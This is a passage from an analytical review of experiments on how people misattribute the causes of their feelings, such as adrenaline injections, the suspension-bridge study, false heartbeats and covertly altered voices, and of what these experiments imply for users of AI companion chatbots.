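In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, a study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish feeling more capable from feeling in control of a particular exchange. Some participants said that chatbots had made them better at naming and managing their emotions, but Beacock and colleagues warn that these perceived gains may not match real ones. They recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so they would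 have missed those who had tried one, found it unhelpful and stopped.

### Matching and clashing cues

A cue that matches someone's mood gives them little reason to look for an outside cause. Fifteen of Day's users liked the way it matched their tone, and one felt understood when it told her she was so fried she could barely form words. Users were less forgiving of mismatches. Day returned one man's cheerful greeting and then kept insisting there must be something nice to be happy about. Five participants objected when it described doing physical things, such as making coffee or eating lunch. Another said she would feel comfortable until an answer "felt really AI".

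These interviews can support only the half of the prediction about clashing cues, because people can't report a matching cue that influenced them without their noticing. A matching message may also be accurate, in which case people have no reason to resist it.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the two kinds of cue might work so differently. Suppose someone feels low during an evening chat and considers two explanations: "this feeling is about my own life" and "the companion stirred it". Before thinking about what the companion wrote, they give the first a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. They then recall a message that fitted their mood, such as "You sound worn out tonight". They think a chat would contain a message like that with probability 0.8 if the feeling came from their own life, and 0.6 if the companion had stirred it. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability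 by the matching likelihood, then divides by the total:

$$P(\text{own life} \mid \text{fitting cue}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.56}{0.74} \approx 0.76$$

Now suppose that the message was jarring instead, such as "You never ask how I feel". They think a chat would contain something like that with probability only 0.1 if the feeling came from their own life, but still 0.6 if the companion had stirred it:

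$$P(\text{own life} \mid \text{jarring cue}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.07}{0.25} = 0.28$$

(The two values of 0.6 can add up to more than 1 because the same chat could contain both kinds of message.)

If a companion's message fits the situation, the person becomes slightly surer that the feeling is about their own life, even if the companion prompted it. They are more likely to suspect the companion of causing the feeling when the message is jarring. Both conclusions follow reasonably from what the person believes about how companions behave.

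That belief can change. Suppose they learn that the company trains its companion to match users' moods, and they raise from 0.6 to 0.9 the probability that a companion that had stirred the feeling would send a fitting message. The same message now lowers the probability of "my own life" from 0.7 to 0.56 / 0.83, or about 0.67, so it is weak evidence against the explanation it used to support.

The example treats the two explanations as alternatives, but real causes can act together. A bad day at work may have made someone sad, and a tender message may have made them sadder. It would then be better to ask how much of the sadness would remain without the message, and a probability of 0.76 doesn't measure that. People may not reason like this at all. The calculation shows only that a sensible person could make the predicted mistake.

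### Why the theories may not carry over

One difficulty for the comparator is that feelings don't come from motor commands. Kong tries to extend agency beyond movement by treating decisions as mental actions, and cites people with schizophrenia who experience some of their own thoughts as coming from someone else. This suggests that the sense of authorship can fail without any movement. But a feeling such as guilt isn't a decision either, because nobody commits to it. This objection seems right, and it rules out using the comparator to explain how people identify their feelings. It weakens the five predictions much less, because they depend mainly on how people infer causes. Users also perform actions in a chat, such as typing an affectionate reply, and may then draw conclusions from them.

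A second difficulty is that a companion's cue is a social signal. "I'll miss you" is addressed to someone, whereas the tones used in agency experiments have no meaning. People can feel sad in response to another's sadness without mistaking it for their own. Some evidence also suggests that emotional expression does not affect the sense of agency. Glawe and colleagues describe two experiments in which a robot's positive or negative facial expression did not change how much agency people felt, although in one of them people felt less agency when the robot looked away. If companions are similar, their cues may change what users feel without changing how much control they feel, and theories of emotional contagion would then be more useful than theories of agency.

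Users also know that they are talking to an AI. The philosopher Tom Roberts, whose work is covered in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, argues that they treat a chatbot as a fictional character. They make believe that it is a friend and feel real warmth, yet have few qualms about wiping its memory. If he is right, most users understand the source of the feeling about as well as a cinema audience does. Some of Day's users took the fiction more seriously. They had agreed to talk to a chatbot that mimicked human behaviour, but one man stopped trolling it because he felt he was being mean to someone. Users can also know that a character is fictional without knowing what it is for. Roberts himself warns that because such characters seem friendly, they may persuade people of things that are false or unethical.

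Finally, laboratory experiments last minutes, while people may use a companion for months. Yun and colleagues' participants used Day for an average of 26 days but actively chatted for only 3.4 hours, far less than someone with a nightly habit would. Long exposure could make a companion's cues less convincing or more so. Eight participants found Day fake when it kept returning to old topics, so repetition can expose a technique. But one felt by the last session that Day had come to know what type of person he was.

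People may also notice that something is wrong and carry on anyway. Beacock and colleagues describe a business owner whose chatbot promised her an investor presentation and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to deliver it. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had earlier helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Similarly, a jarring message from a companion someone has used for many months might annoy them without changing what they do.

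## Experiments on misread arousal and false heartbeats

Experimenters have studied misread arousal in two main ways. They can arouse someone's body and hide the real cause, or leave the body alone and give the person false information about it, such as a recording of a racing heart. The first method can lead people to attribute their arousal to the wrong cause, while the second can lead them to mistake the recorded heartbeat for their own.

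### Adrenaline and an actor

In 1924, the Spanish physician Gregorio Marañón reported the effects of injecting patients with adrenaline, the hormone that makes the heart pound in an emergency. Most reported only physical symptoms, and others said they felt "as if" they were afraid. Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer suspected that the patients didn't feel a full emotion because they knew the injection had caused their symptoms.

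Schachter and Singer's two-factor theory holds that an emotion requires both bodily arousal and a thought that explains the arousal. The arousal determines how strong the emotion is, and the explanation determines whether it is joy, anger or fear. Critchley (2009), in *Psychophysiology of neural, cognitive and affective integration*, gives the example of someone who interprets a racing heart as fear rather than love because they have just seen a spider. The theory's boldest claim is that the same unexplained arousal can become different emotions depending on the situation.

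Schachter and Singer (1962) told male students that they were studying how a vitamin compound called Suproxin affected eyesight. The injection was really adrenaline or, for the placebo group, salt water. They correctly told one group of students who received adrenaline to expect shaking hands, a pounding heart and a flushed face. They told a second group that there would be no side effects, and gave a third a list of false ones, including numb feet and itching.

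Each student then waited in a room with an actor posing as another participant. For some, the actor clowned about, throwing paper planes and playing with a hula hoop. For others, he grew furious over a long, insulting questionnaire they both had to fill in. Afterwards the students rated how happy and how angry they felt, each from 0 to 4. The table gives average happiness minus average anger.

| Injection and what students expected | With the playful actor | With the angry actor |
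|---|---|---|
| Adrenaline, told the true effects | 0.98 | 1.91 |
| Adrenaline, told of no effects | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| Adrenaline, told false effects | 1.90 | not run |
| Placebo | 1.61 | 1.63 |

Students who could explain their symptoms were less affected by the actor's mood than those who couldn't. With the playful actor, the informed and misinformed groups differed by a statistically significant 0.92 points. But the theory also predicts that unexplained arousal will produce more emotion than no arousal. In that comparison, students who expected no effects scored 0.17 points above the placebo group with the playful actor and 0.24 below it with the angry one, and neither difference was significant.

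The students who met the angry actor also rated themselves as more happy than angry in every group. Schachter and Singer suggested that these students did not want to admit irritation because they were earning extra credit for taking part. However, observers behind a one-way mirror saw more angry behaviour in the adrenaline group that expected no effects than in the placebo group.

Schachter and Singer attributed the weak contrast with the placebo to some students having worked out for themselves that the injection was causing their symptoms. When they left those students out, the contrast became stronger. Their explanation is reasonable, but they chose whom to exclude after the experiment, based on what the students had said about their symptoms. The students who blamed the injection may simply have been the ones who weren't feeling much emotion.

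The gap between informed and uninformed students may also have another explanation. In 1975, Calvert-Boyanowsky and Leventhal argued that an accurate warning calms people directly, because they know what is coming. If so, the informed students could have been less emotional even if they judged the cause of their arousal in the same way as the uninformed students.

If the theory is right, the students were mistaken mainly about the cause of their feelings. They overlooked the injection and adopted the label the actor suggested. Unlike many later experiments, this one measured people's own feelings. But according to the theory, a student who interpreted his pounding heart as high spirits really was in high spirits, and was wrong only about what caused them.

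### Attempts to repeat it

Schachter himself was cautious about the result. In another paper that same year, he and Ladd Wheeler called the differences between adrenaline and placebo significant "at best, at borderline levels", as quoted by Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research. In Schachter and Wheeler's own experiment, students given adrenaline, a placebo or a sedative watched a comic film. The adrenaline group seemed the most amused and the sedated group the least, but the difference between adrenaline and placebo was again not significant.

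Schachter and Singer did test their main comparisons in the 1962 experiment, but the important ones gave weak results. The blog goes further and concludes that nobody had tested anything. It relies on a letter about only four tables, in which Schachter complained that the journal had printed "ns", for "not significant", where he had run no tests.

Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo tried to reproduce the euphoria half of the experiment in 1979. They injected students with adrenaline or a placebo and told those given adrenaline to expect symptoms unrelated to arousal. The aroused students were no more susceptible to the playful actor's mood than students given the placebo, and he left them no happier than a neutral actor did.

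In the same year, Christina Maslach used hypnosis instead of an injection. She suggested to students that they would become aroused when they saw a certain cue, and told them to forget why. The students reported negative feelings whether the actor was cheerful or angry. Maslach acknowledged that her questionnaire may have contributed to this, since there are more words for bad feelings than for good ones. Still, her result and Marshall and Zimbardo's count against the idea that unexplained arousal is neutral until people label it from their surroundings, because it seems to be unpleasant from the start.

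Critchley objects to two-factor theory's idea of arousal as a single quantity that goes up or down, because the nervous system adjusts the heart, gut, skin and pupils in different combinations. In one study Critchley describes, people's hearts responded more strongly to sad and angry faces than to happy and disgusted ones. Such differences are crude, but they may limit which emotions a person can confuse.

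In 1983, Rainer Reisenzein reviewed two decades of research on the theory. He found no convincing evidence that emotions require arousal, or that people create emotions by labelling arousal they can't explain. He did find support for the more modest claim that arousal from an unrelated source can intensify an emotion, partly because people misjudge where the arousal came from.

Joanne Cantor, Dolf Zillmann and Jennings Bryant provided one of the better demonstrations of that claim in 1975. They had men exercise and then watch an erotic film after different delays. Immediately after the exercise, the men's hearts were still racing and they knew why. Some minutes later, their bodies were still aroused, but they thought they had recovered. After a longer delay, they had recovered. The men who watched the film while still aroused but believing they had recovered reported the most sexual arousal.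 They were rating their own feelings, and the effect appeared only when they had lost track of a real cause of their arousal.

### The swaying bridge

In the best-known study of misread arousal, *Some Evidence for Heightened Sexual Attraction Under Conditions of High Anxiety* (Dutton and Aron, 1974), a woman approached men on a swaying suspension bridge over a canyon near Vancouver. The bridge was about 1.5 metres wide and hung 70 metres above rocks and rapids. She also approached men on a solid bridge three metres above a stream. She asked each man to write a short story about a picture of a woman covering her face, then gave him her phone number in case he wanted to hear more about the project.

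Of the men who took her number, nine of 18 from the high bridge called, compared with two of 16 from the low one. Raters scored the stories for sexual content from 1 to 5, and the averages were 2.47 and 1.41. When a man did the interviewing, the bridges made little difference. (His averages, 0.80 and 0.61, are below the minimum of the scale, which Dutton and Aron don't explain.)

Tourists who choose a frightening bridge may also be bolder about phoning strangers, so Dutton and Aron ran a second study on the suspension bridge alone. They compared men who were crossing it with men who had crossed at least ten minutes earlier. They reported calls from 13 of 20 men in the crossing group and seven of 23 in the rested group, a significant difference.

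That comparison contains a mistake. Szczucka (2012), in *Attraction at first fright*, noticed that only 19 of the rested men had accepted the number, so the second proportion should be seven of 19, which makes the call rates 65% and 37% (p = .08). She also points out that men in both groups were about equally willing to fill in the questionnaire and take the number, which is odd if those on the bridge felt more attracted at that moment. Their fear must have worn off by the time they phoned.

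Szczucka goes too far when she treats the corrected result as evidence of a weak or nonexistent effect. She estimates that the odds of calling were 3.18 times as high on the bridge, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.86 to 11.78. That range includes both no effect and a very large one, so the study was too small to settle the matter. The difference in the stories remained significant both times.

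Dutton and Aron also ran a laboratory experiment in which male students, assigned by coin toss, expected either a painful electric shock or a mild tingle while sitting near a woman posing as another participant. Men who expected pain said they were more interested in kissing or dating her. The coin toss avoided the bridge study's problem of men choosing which bridge to cross, but the experiment raised another problem, because men expecting a strong shock reported less anxiety when the other participant was a woman than when he was a man.

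Kenrick and Cialdini (1977) argued in *Romantic attraction* that people like those whose presence reduces their fear, much as they like anything that brings relief. This would explain such a pattern. The men in these experiments could see what was frightening them, so they had no obvious need to explain their arousal as attraction. On this account, a man who is attracted to the woman because she calms him has not mistaken fear for attraction.

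Attempts to reproduce the attraction effect have given mixed results. In 1979, Douglas Kenrick, Robert Cialdini and Darwyn Linder reported four studies in which frightening circumstances did not make people like another participant more. FORRT's *Some evidence for heightened sexual attraction under conditions of high anxiety*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their report as the only replication. Szczucka also lists a failed attempt from 1983.

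Kenrick and Linder later obtained the effect themselves in *Arousal and Attraction* (Allen, Kenrick and colleagues, 1989). Using a fear method based on Dutton and Aron's, they and their new colleagues found that frightened participants were more attracted to the other person. They also added conditions that drew participants' attention to the real source of their arousal, and they interpreted the results as evidence against misattribution. They proposed that arousal strengthens whatever response the situation already favours, just as it can make a practised runner faster, and that the person doesn't have to reach any conclusion about the cause of the arousal.

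Foster and colleagues (1998), in a meta-analysis also called *Arousal and Attraction*, similarly found that arousal affected attraction even when its source was fairly clear. In Lewandowski and Aron (2004), *Distinguishing arousal from novelty and challenge in initial romantic attraction*, pairs of strangers who played physically arousing games liked each other more than those who played calmer ones. But each player's partner had helped cause the arousal, so attributing it to the partner was partly correct.

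The bridge study is a poor example of people mistaking the cause of a feeling, even if its main result is real. Nobody asked the men what they thought was making their hearts pound. If people attribute a feeling to the most prominent plausible cause, the men should have attributed their pounding hearts to the canyon below them.

### Giving people something else to blame

In Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore's account, known as mood as information, people often answer a hard question, such as how their life is going, by asking themselves how they feel. This usually works well enough, since someone whose life is going badly tends to feel bad, but it misleads them when the mood has an unrelated cause. If they have overlooked that cause, pointing it out should correct the judgement.

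In a study published in 1983, an interviewer telephoned students in Illinois on sunny or rainy spring days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. She claimed to be calling from Chicago so that she could plausibly ask, "How's the weather down there?" Students who heard no mention of the weather were less satisfied on rainy days than on sunny ones. The gap almost disappeared among students she first asked about the weather, and it disappeared among a third group, who were told that the research was about weather and mood.

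Even after hearing the weather mentioned, the students in the rain still reported a lower mood, but they seemed to stop treating it as evidence about their lives. They had been wrong about what their mood meant, and correcting that mistake changed how they judged their lives but not how they felt. People do roughly the same thing when they put off decisions about their marriage after a bad night's sleep.

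The correction worked only for bad moods. Students on sunny days answered much the same whether or not the interviewer mentioned the weather. In another experiment in the same paper, Schwarz and Clore had people recall happy or sad events in a room that supposedly made its occupants tense or elated. Attributing their mood to the room reduced the effect of sad memories on people's life satisfaction, but those who recalled happy events didn't discount their good mood. Perhaps people look for the causes of a feeling mainly when they want to get rid of it.

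Later evidence has weakened the case for the weather effect. Schwarz and Clore had only about 14 students in each group. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day each one answered and found no reliable relationship. In 2017, Stevie Yap and colleagues reported nine studies of whether temporary moods influence life satisfaction, including attempts to repeat the original experiments. The effects were mostly small or undetectable.

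Schwarz and Clore's effect may have been larger because they chose strikingly pleasant and unpleasant days in spring, whereas the survey averaged over ordinary days all year. Yap and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. The large survey didn't test whether mentioning the weather corrects the judgement. But if the weather doesn't reliably change the judgement, a reminder has little to correct, and the disappearance of the gap in 1983 becomes hard to interpret.

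Other attempts to give people something else to blame have had an equally uneven record:

- In 1970, Michael Storms and Richard Nisbett gave people with insomnia a dummy pill and told some of them that it would make them alert. Those people reported falling asleep sooner, supposedly because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying about it. Five years later, Kellogg and Baron got the opposite result.
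- In another series of experiments, a sudden fright made women more attracted to a male experimenter. Suggesting that a pill or a noise had caused their arousal barely reduced the attraction. Waiting a while before asking for ratings did reduce it, as one would expect if the arousal itself was doing the work.
- *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors* (2016) reports a failure to reproduce a finding about the brain's electrical response to making a mistake. The response was supposed to change when people could blame their anxiety on something else.

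Zanna and Cooper's essay-writing experiment with the inert pill belongs to this group and came out as predicted. So a false explanation sometimes changes what people conclude from a feeling, but it changes the feeling itself much less reliably.

### Heartbeats that belong to nobody

In all these studies the bodily feeling was real, but in 1966 Stuart Valins tested whether people would respond to arousal they only believed they had. He showed male students photographs of partly undressed women while playing what he said were the students' own heartbeats. The sounds were actually recordings that sped up or slowed down during half of the pictures. The men rated those pictures as more attractive and tended to choose them when offered photographs to take home.

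Valins also played the same recordings to a comparison group who believed they were meaningless noise, and the sounds affected them much less. Since the sounds were the same, this is good evidence that the men's beliefs about whose heart they were hearing mattered. The experiment is also a fairly pure case of mistaken ownership, like what might happen with a watch that displays an invented pulse. However, the men rated the photographs, so they may have concluded "she must be attractive, because my heart jumped" without feeling anything extra.

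The effect needed time to develop. In 1971, Barefoot and Straub found that it vanished when the men saw each picture too briefly to study it. Apparently, a man who heard his heart rate change would search the picture for a reason and find one. That would explain the more worrying result that participants went on preferring the same photographs after Valins told them the heartbeats had been fake, since they had already noticed a smile or a pose they liked.

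More recent experiments have used emotional faces instead of attractive photographs. In 2007, Marcus Gray and colleagues played false heartbeats to people in a brain scanner while they rated faces, so the ratings again concerned someone else's emotion. Patchitt, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment* that neutral faces seemed more emotionally intense when the beats were faster or slower than the person's own heartbeat. Ratings of clearly happy or angry faces changed less. The effect was larger in people with more activity in the amygdala and the right anterior insula, regions involved in emotion and in sensing the body.

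Patchitt and colleagues wondered whether a pulse people felt would be more convincing than one they heard. They attached a vibrating device to the right hands of volunteers in a scanner and made the vibration so faint that people stopped noticing it when their attention drifted. It pulsed 20% faster than the person's heart, 20% slower, or at the same average rate, and in some blocks it was off. In each 20-second block, the volunteers rated five faces from −4 (strongly negative) to 4 (strongly positive). Forty people supplied usable ratings.

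On average, a fast or slow pulse made no detectable difference (p = .274 for the effect of feedback). Patchitt and colleagues then looked at the order of the faces within each block, partly because a graph of the data suggested a pattern. With a fast pulse, ratings of negative faces became more negative by about 0.21 points with each successive face. With a slow pulse, ratings of both positive and negative faces moved towards neutral. Without a pulse, the ratings did not drift.

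This is an interesting lead, but there are several reasons to be careful with it. A drift of 0.21 points per face adds up to about 0.85 between the first face and the fifth. If the volunteers had started each block unaffected and gradually absorbed the false pulse, their average rating in the block should have moved by about half that, or 0.43 points, but the averages showed no reliable shift. The drift could leave the average unchanged only if the first face seemed less negative with the fast pulse than with none, and it isn't clear why it would.

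The pulse that matched the person's own average rate should have been a neutral comparison, but ratings of positive faces fell by 0.22 points per face while it was running, about as steep a drift as the fast pulse produced for negative faces. Patchitt and colleagues suggest that this happened because the device kept a perfectly regular beat, unlike a heart, and so was still out of step. If so, the important factor may be a mismatch between the pulse and the heartbeat rather than a belief that one's heart is racing. The separate calculations of drift also treated 1,600 ratings from the same 40 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

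Patchitt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that bears more directly on what people themselves feel. Participants faced a stressful social task while a device on the wrist pulsed more slowly than a resting heart. They reported less anxiety than people who received no pulse, and their skin showed less sign of arousal, but their heart rates were no different. Because the comparison group felt no tapping at all, the experiment can't rule out the possibility that slow, steady tapping is soothing even when nobody mistakes it for a heartbeat.

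### False heartbeats before a shock

The clearest recent evidence about people's own feelings comes from research on pain. In Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026), *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, 34 volunteers spent a minute listening through headphones to a heartbeat presented as their own before receiving an electric shock on the skin. Sometimes the beat matched their heart rate, and sometimes it was faster or slower. After each shock, they rated how intense and unpleasant it was.

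People rated identical shocks as more intense after the fast heartbeat than after the slow one (d = 0.57, a medium effect by convention). They also rated them as more unpleasant (d = 0.48). Almost all of the difference came from the fast heartbeat, as the slow one did not lower the ratings compared with an accurate one.

The volunteers' real hearts also beat more slowly during the fast recording than during the slow one. Parrotta and colleagues had predicted this, because a quickening heartbeat suggests danger, and people's hearts typically slow briefly as they focus on something painful that is about to happen. If the volunteers' hearts had merely matched the rhythm of the sound, they would have beaten faster during the fast recording.

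Parrotta and colleagues explain both findings with a theory that the brain continually predicts the state of the body and combines the prediction with signals from it. The brain would weigh these cues in much the same way as the cues for agency described earlier. Most people sense their own heartbeat rather poorly, so the brain may give a lot of weight to a loud, regular one in their headphones.

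To test whether the tempo alone was responsible, Parrotta and colleagues repeated the procedure with 29 other people, replacing the heartbeat with an ordinary tone. The effects on pain and on the heart were much smaller. The difference in heart rate between the fast and slow tones was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the difference in the first experiment. The change in heart rate differed significantly between the two experiments (p = .033).

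The tone control doesn't show whether the heartbeat affected listeners because they thought it was their own or simply because it was a heartbeat. Film-makers use pounding hearts on soundtracks to frighten audiences who know the sound isn't coming from their own chests. Valins's method would separate the two possibilities if everyone heard the same heartbeat and half of them were told that it belonged to somebody else. If the shocks hurt just as much in both groups, the sound was working as a threatening cue, and listeners didn't need to mistake it for their own heart.

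Even with that gap, the experiment showed that false information about people's bodies altered their reports of their own experience and, slightly, their actual heart rates, which ratings of photographs and faces can't show. Pain has an unpleasant, emotional side, but it is still quite different from guilt or affection. The experiment is also new, and the effects on heart rate were only just significant (p = .046 for the main comparison), so it needs repeating.

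### Which results survive

The idea that people can turn unexplained arousal into almost any emotion has not held up. By the early 1980s, only one of the few direct tests had even partly supported it. Arousal from one source can strengthen a reaction to something else, at least when that reaction already suits the situation. False heartbeats can influence judgements of pictures and probably of pain, though the details vary between experiments. It is still plausible that people sometimes use their mood as information when they reason, but the weather study is no longer good evidence for this.

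This gives only limited support to the second prediction, that users will attribute a feeling to their relationship with an AI companion and overlook the product's design. Someone already agitated after an argument at work may well find a tender message more moving than usual, but the experiments provide much less evidence about how that person would explain the feeling. Most of them measured the strength of a response and inferred the mistaken belief from it, rather than asking people what they thought had caused their feelings. If Allen and colleagues are right, arousal can intensify affection without any mistaken belief.

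In Cantor and colleagues' experiment, participants misread their arousal from exercise only after they thought it had passed. This suggests that companion users would be most likely to make a similar mistake once they think they have calmed down. Someone who opens the app while still furious about an argument knows why they are angry. An hour later, feeling calm but not fully recovered, they may be readier to attribute what they feel to the companion.

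The third prediction, that a cue has less effect once people notice that it comes from outside, seems to depend on when they notice. Valins's recordings had little effect on men who knew from the start that the sounds weren't their own heartbeats. Other men were told only afterwards, and they kept their preferences, having by then found reasons of their own. A user who learns after six months that a company tuned its companion's farewells may similarly have many other reasons to be fond of it, some of them good.

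The weather study, though weak, also fits the idea that noticing a cause changes people's conclusions more than their feelings. A label identifying the source of a companion's message might then help someone decide whether to renew a subscription without easing the pang the message causes. The asymmetry that Schwarz and Clore found would make pleasant cues the hardest to discount, because few people look for a reason why they feel appreciated.

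## Experiments that secretly change how a person's own voice sounds

People know their own voices much better than their own heartbeats, and they use their voices to express emotion. Experimenters can alter a person's voice as the person speaks, play it back through headphones almost instantly, and ask how the speaker feels. These experiments test mistaken ownership more directly than most of the heartbeat experiments because the speakers rate their own feelings.

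### Reading a story in an altered voice

Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues reported the first experiment of this kind in *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states* (2016). They built software that could make a voice sound happy, sad or afraid. Lund University's *The way you sound affects your mood* explains that the happy setting made the voice sound more positive by changing its pitch and inflection, more confident by evening out its loudness, and more excited by filtering out low frequencies. For fear, the software made the voice tremble. The speaker heard the altered voice about 20 milliseconds later.

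According to Waseda University's *How do our own voices affect our emotional states?*, 112 Japanese participants rated their emotions before and after reading a short story aloud while listening to themselves. Two minutes into the reading, software gradually began to change how their voices sounded to them. Science Friday's *The Emotive Power of Voice* adds that the researchers did not tell participants that the ratings and the reading were part of the same experiment, which gave them less reason to report the mood they thought the researchers wanted.

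Only 16 people, or 14%, said they noticed that their voices had been altered, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Among the rest, those who heard themselves sounding happy reported more positive moods than people who heard their normal voices, and those who heard themselves sounding sad reported less positive ones. Their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, also suggested that the altered voices had affected them emotionally. But people sweat more with any kind of arousal, so only the mood ratings are evidence that a happy voice made people happier.

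The readers did not adjust their pitch to cancel the change either. If people constantly checked their voices against the emotion they meant to express, as they check other actions for errors, a reader who suddenly sounded gloomy should have noticed or corrected it. Aucouturier and colleagues concluded that people instead listen to their own voices to learn how they feel, as self-perception theory would predict.

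A simpler explanation may be that a story seems sadder when anybody reads it in a sad voice, and a sad story can lower a listener's mood. To rule this out, the experiment would have needed a group who heard the altered voice and knew it wasn't really theirs. The 16 people who noticed the change came closest to this, but they were too few to analyse.

### People who noticed and people who didn't

In *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed*, Goupil, Johansson and colleagues (2021) made the alteration easier to detect so that they could compare people who noticed it with people who didn't. They analysed data from 48 people, mostly in their early twenties. Each read 36 short scenarios aloud, such as receiving good or bad news, and then talked about how they would feel. Reading and talking took 79 seconds on average. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100,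 how pleasant the feeling would be, how aroused they would be, and how confident they were in their answer.

The software made their voices sound happy in 12 of the scenarios and sad in another 12, and it did not alter them in another 12. The setting changed every four scenarios. The happy setting raised the pitch by 50 cents, or half a semitone, and brightened the sound as smiling does. The sad setting lowered the pitch by 70 cents and dulled the higher frequencies. A voice at 200 hertz would have risen to about 206 hertz or dropped to about 192.

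At the end, an experimenter who had not heard the sessions asked each person increasingly direct questions. Goupil and colleagues judged that 17 people had noticed the alteration and 31 had not. Of those who had not, 23 said their voices had sounded absolutely fine, and the other eight blamed the headphones for any strangeness.

| Rating | What the altered voice did | Did noticing change the effect? |
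|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | The happy voice raised it among people who had not noticed | Yes (p = .026) |
| Confidence | The sad voice lowered it among people who had not noticed | Not significantly (p = .58) |
| Arousal | Both voices raised it slightly | Not significantly (p = .9) |

The main result was that, among people who hadn't noticed the alteration, the happy voice raised expected pleasantness compared with their normal voice (d = 0.51, p = .014). Here d is the average change relative to how much the change varied from person to person, so it reflects consistency more than size. The average change was 0.16 of a standard deviation, based on each person's ratings with an unaltered voice. Another group had rated the pleasant scenarios about 30 points higher than the unpleasant ones, so the change was probably only a few points out of 100.

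The people who noticed showed no significant change in pleasantness. Goupil and colleagues conclude that an emotional signal in the voice affects people's feelings only if they believe the signal is their own. This would support the third prediction, that a cue has less effect once people notice it comes from outside. It would also count against the simpler explanation of the 2016 result, because the people who noticed heard the same happy and sad voices as everyone else.

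### How well the conclusion holds up

Goupil and colleagues did not randomly assign who would notice the change in their voice. People who are good at detecting changes in sound may also differ in how they imagine their feelings, and people absorbed in a scenario may be both more responsive to the voice and less likely to notice anything odd about it. Goupil and colleagues checked for a few differences between the groups, including gender and difficulty identifying one's own emotions, and found none. With 17 people in one group, these checks could easily miss a real difference. A stronger experiment would alter everyone's voice and tell a randomly chosen half about it beforehand, much as Valins did with his comparison group.

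It is also unclear what the 17 people had noticed. Only two told the experimenter that someone had intentionally manipulated their voices. Fourteen said something more like "my voice was higher or lower sometimes", which a person could say while believing they had spoken unevenly. If many of them believed this, the experiment shows that the effect disappears when people notice something odd, whether or not they think someone altered their voice.

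The other ratings fit the conclusion less well. Both altered voices raised expected arousal, and noticing the change made no difference, so at least one effect of the altered voice may not depend on self-attribution. Goupil and colleagues doubt that people were merely reacting to an unexpected sound, since neither conscious nor unconscious detection changed the effect, but they have no firm explanation for it. The sad voice had a significant effect on confidence only among people who hadn't noticed the change, but the two groups did not differ significantly, so this doesn't show that noticing removed the effect.

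The evidence is weak even for pleasantness. Among participants who hadn't noticed the change to their voices, the difference between the happy and sad voices fell just short of significance (p = .07), and the sad voice had no overall effect compared with the normal one. A sad voice had lowered people's moods in 2016, so that half of the earlier result did not replicate.

A further analysis suggests why. The sad voice lowered ratings when people imagined something pleasant, with 43% falling in the lower half of each person's own range, compared with 32% for their normal voice. The happy voice mainly affected unpleasant scenarios, reducing the share of low ratings from 72% to 64%. A cheerful tone may add little to good news because people expect it, or the same change in pitch may mean different things in different situations. Goupil and colleagues had not designed the experiment to test this,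 so the pattern needs confirming.

If this result is real, it complicates the fifth prediction, that people notice and resist clashing cues more than matching ones, because the voices that clashed with the scenario had more influence in this experiment. But the changes were subtle and came through a channel that people trusted, and neither is true of a companion's jarring remark.

The ratings also concerned imagined feelings. After hearing themselves talk brightly about losing a job, someone might decide it wouldn't be so bad but feel no happier at that moment. The 2016 study measured people's actual moods but could not test whether self-attribution mattered, while the second study tested self-attribution only with imagined feelings.

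Goupil and colleagues describe their experiment as a partial replication, and three of the four authors had also worked on the original study. No independent group seems to have published a replication of the emotional effect since 2021. Later research with altered voices has mostly examined how people control their pitch and whether they accept a strange voice as their own.

### Correcting a change without noticing it

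People tend to lower their pitch when they hear their own voice come back higher than they intended, and to raise it when the voice comes back too low. Researchers call this acoustic compensation. According to the comparator model, people are correcting a mismatch between the pitch they intended and the pitch they heard.

Of the 31 people who noticed nothing in the experiment by Goupil and colleagues, 15 still compensated for at least one of the alterations to their voice. The researchers took this as a sign that these people had unconsciously detected that the sound was not their own. When people did not compensate, the happy voice raised expected pleasantness compared with both the normal voice (d = 0.93) and the sad voice (d = 0.92). The altered voice had no significant effect when they did compensate, even though their corrections were too small to cancel the alteration. With the happy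 setting, the voice they heard was still higher than normal.

These effects look large, but they come from dividing 31 people into smaller groups. The difference between compensated and uncompensated scenarios was only just significant (p = .047). Goupil and colleagues also counted a few people as compensating even though their pitch had moved in the wrong direction, rising when the happy setting raised it.

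People seem able to compensate for a change in their voice without consciously detecting it. Suchý, Behroozmand and Railo (2025), in *Conscious and unconscious perception of pitch shifts in auditory feedback during vocalization*, analysed data from 30 people who held a vowel while software shifted its pitch by an amount each could only just detect. After every attempt, they rated how clearly they had noticed a shift. Their voices compensated even when they reported noticing nothing. When they did notice a shift, they compensated more strongly about half a second after it. So the brain can register that a sound is wrong before the speaker knows it, but that doesn't mean it has attributed the sound to someone else.

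It may have decided the opposite. Franken, Hartsuiker and colleagues (2020), in *Speaking with an alien voice*, argue that people can use a sound to correct their speech only if they treat it as their own. Drivers, after all, correct the steering of their own car and not of the car in the next lane. On this view, compensation is a sign of ownership, and Goupil and colleagues have interpreted it backwards. (Johansson and Lars Hall are co-authors of both papers.)

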